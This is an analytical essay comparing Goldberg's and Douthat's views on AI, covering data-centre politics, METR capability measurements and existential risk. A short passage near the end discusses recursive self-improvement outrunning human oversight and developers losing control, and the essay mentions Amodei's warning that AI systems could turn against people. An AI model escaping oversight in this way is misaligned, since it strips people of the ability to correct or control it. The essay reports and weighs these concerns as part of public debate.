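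Democrats made more use of the issue in the elections. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, made data centres central to his campaign and called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, the Democrats James Talarico and Gina Hinojosa won the races for senator and governor. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Talarico wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres and that Hinojosa had urged the sitting governor to impose a moratorium. But Democrats did well in general, so it is hard to say how many votes data centres won them. Bonatesta reports that they will control a majority of state legislative chambers for the first time since 2010.

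Not all Republicans have followed Trump. James Fishback, who ran for governor of Florida, called for a moratorium on data centres, and Day (2026), in *The Left Is Right About AI*, urged readers of The American Conservative not to let polarization prevent careful thought about the technology. Still, after November the louder threats came from Democrats. Senator Ed Markey said tech executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Passing laws will be harder. As a US senator, Talarico cannot end a state tax exemption, but Hinojosa can try to impose the moratorium she asked for once she becomes governor in January 2027.

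## Where Goldberg and Douthat differ on AI

This section compares what Goldberg and Douthat wrote separately about AI. Of the *Matter of Opinion* hosts, Douthat has the best-documented views on AI, so the comparison leaves out Cottle, Lozada and Polgreen.

Goldberg and Douthat agree more than their politics would suggest. Both consider AI powerful and dangerous, and both dislike many of its effects on art and education. They differ mainly over who should respond. Goldberg blames tech companies and their political allies, and wants a party to stand up to them. Douthat thinks it is too late to stop AI. He favours gradual regulation and clearer moral judgements about how people use the technology.

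### Does the left underrate AI?

Douthat (2026), in *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, compares the present to the early 1500s, when Europeans knew that Columbus had found something but not how much. Some people tell Douthat that AI will matter about as much as the internet, which he likens to finding a few profitable islands. Others expect a second Industrial Revolution, which he likens to finding whole continents. Still others expect humans to merge with machines or be killed by them, and he compares these people to Ponce de León seeking the Fountain of Youth. Douthat does not assume that the middle view will be right about AI, as it was about the New World. He cannot code and lives far from Silicon Valley, so he relies on other people's conflicting reports. He asks readers to shift some of their attention from Trump to AI.

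In a follow-up for The New York Times, he accused progressives of dismissing AI's abilities in a way that was "increasingly detached from how fast the tech is moving". He found it odd that the same people often warned that fascists and plutocrats would use this supposedly useless technology to oppress the world. He also complained that the left's alternatives had little agenda behind them.

Douthat admitted that he was generalizing, and he quoted nobody who fitted the description. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* gives examples. The writer Cory Doctorow called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and in autumn 2025 the magazine n+1 predicted that AI's progress would stall. Much of this scepticism comes from the linguist Emily Bender, who argues that a system trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle" learn meaning. Chatbots produce text by predicting the next word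 or part of a word, but doing this well across a wide range of writing may require a model to represent what the writing is about. Developers now also train models to work through problems step by step.

METR's tests are some of the best evidence on how fast AI is improving. Its researchers give models tasks and measure each task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On METR's original plot, the time horizon of leading models doubled every four months, or grew eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

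A time horizon of a full working day would not mean that a model could replace an employee for a day. The model would still fail about half of tasks that long, and the gains are clearest on tasks with checkable answers, which much office work lacks. Models did worse when METR tested their judgement. Newsroom America reports that models tried to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best when a computer can check the answer.

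So n+1's forecast was wrong, and "autocomplete" is a poor description of what current models can do. No test score could refute Bender's argument, because it is about what counts as meaning. Sceptics who say that AI lacks judgement in open-ended work also still have a point, at least for now.

Douthat's charge fits Goldberg badly, since most of her December column assumes that AI is powerful. She is more explicit in *Play probes dangers of confidence in 'our' AI tools* (Goldberg, 2026), a February column about *Data*, an off-Broadway play in which a programmer's algorithm predicts people's behaviour with alarming accuracy. She writes that she did not know whether such technology was close when she saw the play. She then revised her view of AI's abilities upwards after reading in The Atlantic about Mantic, a start-up whose AI outperforms many of the best human forecasters in politics, sports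 and entertainment.

Transformer makes an exception for the Times and for left-of-centre politicians such as Sanders, who has complained that Congress barely discusses AI. The charge is fairer when applied to some left-wing magazines and academics, though even they have an excuse, since the tech industry had spent much of the previous decade promoting cryptocurrency. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Transformer that chief executives also undermine their own warnings by building technology they say might destroy the world. Newcomers conclude that they are either psychopaths or insincere. Goldberg's better explanation is that they fear a rival will build it first.

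Douthat's complaint about the missing agenda is harder for Goldberg to answer. He thinks the left has to choose between protecting human jobs, even inefficient ones, for the sake of dignity and political power, and accepting automation but taxing the proceeds to pay everyone an income. He notes that some tech leaders already seem to like the second option, since Altman has funded a basic income experiment and Musk promises "universal high income". In her May column, Goldberg leans towards protecting jobs, since she admires the Nordic and Japanese approaches, but she proposes no American version of either. Douthat is open to the same criticism, because he told readers in January that he could not say what the right decisions were.

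### Social harms and existential risk

In their work on AI, Goldberg and Douthat only partly fit a division in which she worries about chatbots and electricity bills and he worries about extinction.

Goldberg's February column addresses catastrophe directly. She quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and says AI is unique among technologies because the people profiting from it sometimes warn that it could destroy humanity. She also discusses "The Adolescence of Technology", a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei warned that AI systems could turn against people or help someone make biological weapons. He also feared that governments could use AI for near-total surveillance, or for propaganda tailored well enough to amount to brainwashing.

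Goldberg spends more time on surveillance than on the other dangers. *Data* is about a company competing for a Department of Homeland Security contract to build a database that tracks immigrants. One of its managers says that if his company does not win the contract, someone worse will. Goldberg thinks he sounds like Alexander Karp of Palantir, whose essay on AI weapons the hosts had recommended in 2023. She fears that powerful people will use AI against people without power, which could happen even if AI never goes rogue.

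Douthat has given existential risk more airtime. In May 2025 he interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI after losing confidence in its commitment to safety. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) asked whether humans were destined to merge with "some kind of machine god" or be destroyed by their own creation. They discussed "AI 2027", a set of predictions in which AI transforms the economy and builds armies of robots. The show notes describe losing one's job as the least of Kokotajlo's worries. In February 2026 Douthat interviewed Amodei on *Interesting Times*.

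Douthat's columns are more cautious than his interview questions, which are weak evidence of what he believes. In *How Fast Can A.I. Change the Workplace?*, Douthat (2026) thinks nobody can look at current models and deny that they could eventually replace many human workers. He is less sure that this will happen as fast as people in the industry expect, or that it will fundamentally change employment rather than reshuffle it.

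Douthat writes with more conviction about culture. In his 2025 column *An Age of Extinction is Coming, Here's How to Survive*, he argues that digital substitutes are often worse than what they replace but succeed because they are addictive and easy to get. He says, for example, that online friendships are thinner than real ones and that streaming algorithms produce mediocre films. He calls the result a "bottleneck", the term for a period in which most of a population dies out. He predicts that languages, churches and even the ability to read will survive only among people who deliberately work to preserve them.

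This is close to Goldberg's complaint that AI threatens the "basic humanity of the arts". Douthat even says he is grateful to progressives who dismiss AI in the name of human exceptionalism, the belief that people have a special status machines lack. He worries that the left may abandon that belief, since some of its thinkers reject the soul and free will, and he asks on what grounds they would then prefer human decisions to more efficient machine ones. A secular critic could answer that human suffering and relationships matter because people experience them, whether or not anyone has an immaterial soul. That answer would not distinguish people from AI systems if the systems also had experiences, which may be why Douthat gives the question such weight. In a May 2026 column excerpted in *Douthat, A.I., and Pope Leo* (2026), he imagines one future in which AI persuades people that their minds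 are just computers, and another in which consciousness seems more mysterious than before and religion gains from it.

Goldberg blames the cultural damage on companies and their owners, while Douthat mostly describes people giving in to temptation. *The Douthat Decade*, an admiring tribute that First Things published when he left the Times, makes only one criticism of him, which Goldberg could also have made. It argues that he sometimes seemed too relaxed about corporate power, and that he portrayed the destruction of familiar institutions as inevitable when particular companies were speeding it up.

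Neither columnist offers much evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The most relevant recent finding concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. If that process outran human oversight, developers could lose control before they noticed a problem. METR studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the "AI 2027" timeline.

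That makes Kokotajlo's predictions about speed look better than they did when Douthat interviewed him. It has much less bearing on his predictions of disaster, because AI could improve very quickly and still do what people want. Mowshowitz thinks that progress this fast would probably kill everyone, but that conclusion also requires an argument for why developers would fail to control the systems they build.

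The present harms Goldberg describes are better documented, but existential risk has far higher stakes, so someone could reasonably worry about both. Choosing between them matters more for policy, because some measures address only one. Parental controls on chatbots, for example, would do nothing about a dangerous model inside a laboratory. The moratorium on data centres that Sanders suggested might help with both, since data centres raise electricity demand and supply the computing power for training AI models.

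### Who could slow AI down?

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, disappointed some critics in 2026 because it called for vigilance rather than resistance. The Princeton scholar Greg Conti wanted the pope to declare "an age of resistance to AI". In *When is it wrong to use artificial intelligence?*, Douthat thinks such a call would have come too late, because AI has already spread through society and created a great deal of wealth and infrastructure, and also too early, because people restrain a technology only after its harms become undeniable. His examples are industrial regulation, which followed industrial abuses, and the backlash against children's smartphones, which could not have happened in 2010.

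Douthat also says that efforts to limit nuclear weapons would have looked very different without Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Goldberg draws on the same history to show that AI's makers foresaw the danger and raced ahead anyway. If they are both right, warnings from inside the industry achieve little, because the makers will ignore them and the public will not act until something terrible happens.

The weakness in Douthat's position is that some disasters leave nobody to learn from them. He acknowledges this and replies that Christians can trust God to allow enough time to tame the technology, unless this is "the last technological temptation of all". That doesn't help readers who don't share his faith. His history also leaves out the leading biologists who in 1974 called for a pause in certain genetic engineering experiments before the work had hurt anyone. Researchers largely kept to the pause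 until they agreed on safety rules the following year. But the field was small and had little money behind it, so the example supports Douthat's view that AI is past the point where restraint is easy.

Goldberg distrusts the claim that AI is inevitable. Matthew Libby, who wrote *Data* and once interviewed for an internship at Palantir, told her that people in tech say "it's coming no matter what" and ask whether you wouldn't rather be the one doing it. Goldberg sees this as a story employees tell themselves so that they can stay. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had recently resigned with a letter saying "the world is in peril", and Zoë Hitzig had left OpenAI over how the company might use people's intimate data for advertising.

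The best argument for continuing to develop AI is competition with China. Amodei wants to supply AI to the intelligence and defence agencies of the United States and its democratic allies so that they can resist autocracies. Goldberg replies that this argument would be sounder if an "aspiring autocrat" did not govern the United States with the tech industry's support. That is a good objection to giving the government powerful surveillance tools, but it does not show that an American slowdown would be safe, because China could still move ahead. A reader who agrees with her about Trump might fear Beijing more. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would address that fear, but she does not discuss one in the column.

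Douthat and Goldberg both want AI higher on the political agenda, but he asks readers to look past Trump to AI, while she sees Trump's alliance with the industry as part of the problem. He advises people who fear extinction to support incremental regulation and political awareness, even if they would prefer a sweeping moratorium. The November votes against data centres suggest that many Americans already find some harms undeniable, so his view that it is "too early" may be out of date for local limits on construction, even if it still holds for AI as a whole.

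Douthat wants critics to respond to AI's cultural harms by condemning particular acts. He wants them to say that cheating with AI is gravely wrong, that a novelist who lets AI write a chapter has committed a "career-ending literary crime", and, to Christians, that treating a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend is a sin. He hopes to persuade a few people, then more, and eventually almost everyone. This could work for uses that depend on individual choice, most of which would be hard to police by law. Shame is less effective against a government database that tracks immigrants, because they never chose to use it and the company that builds it has a contract to fulfil. Goldberg's demand for a political party willing to restrict AI is more practical in that case.
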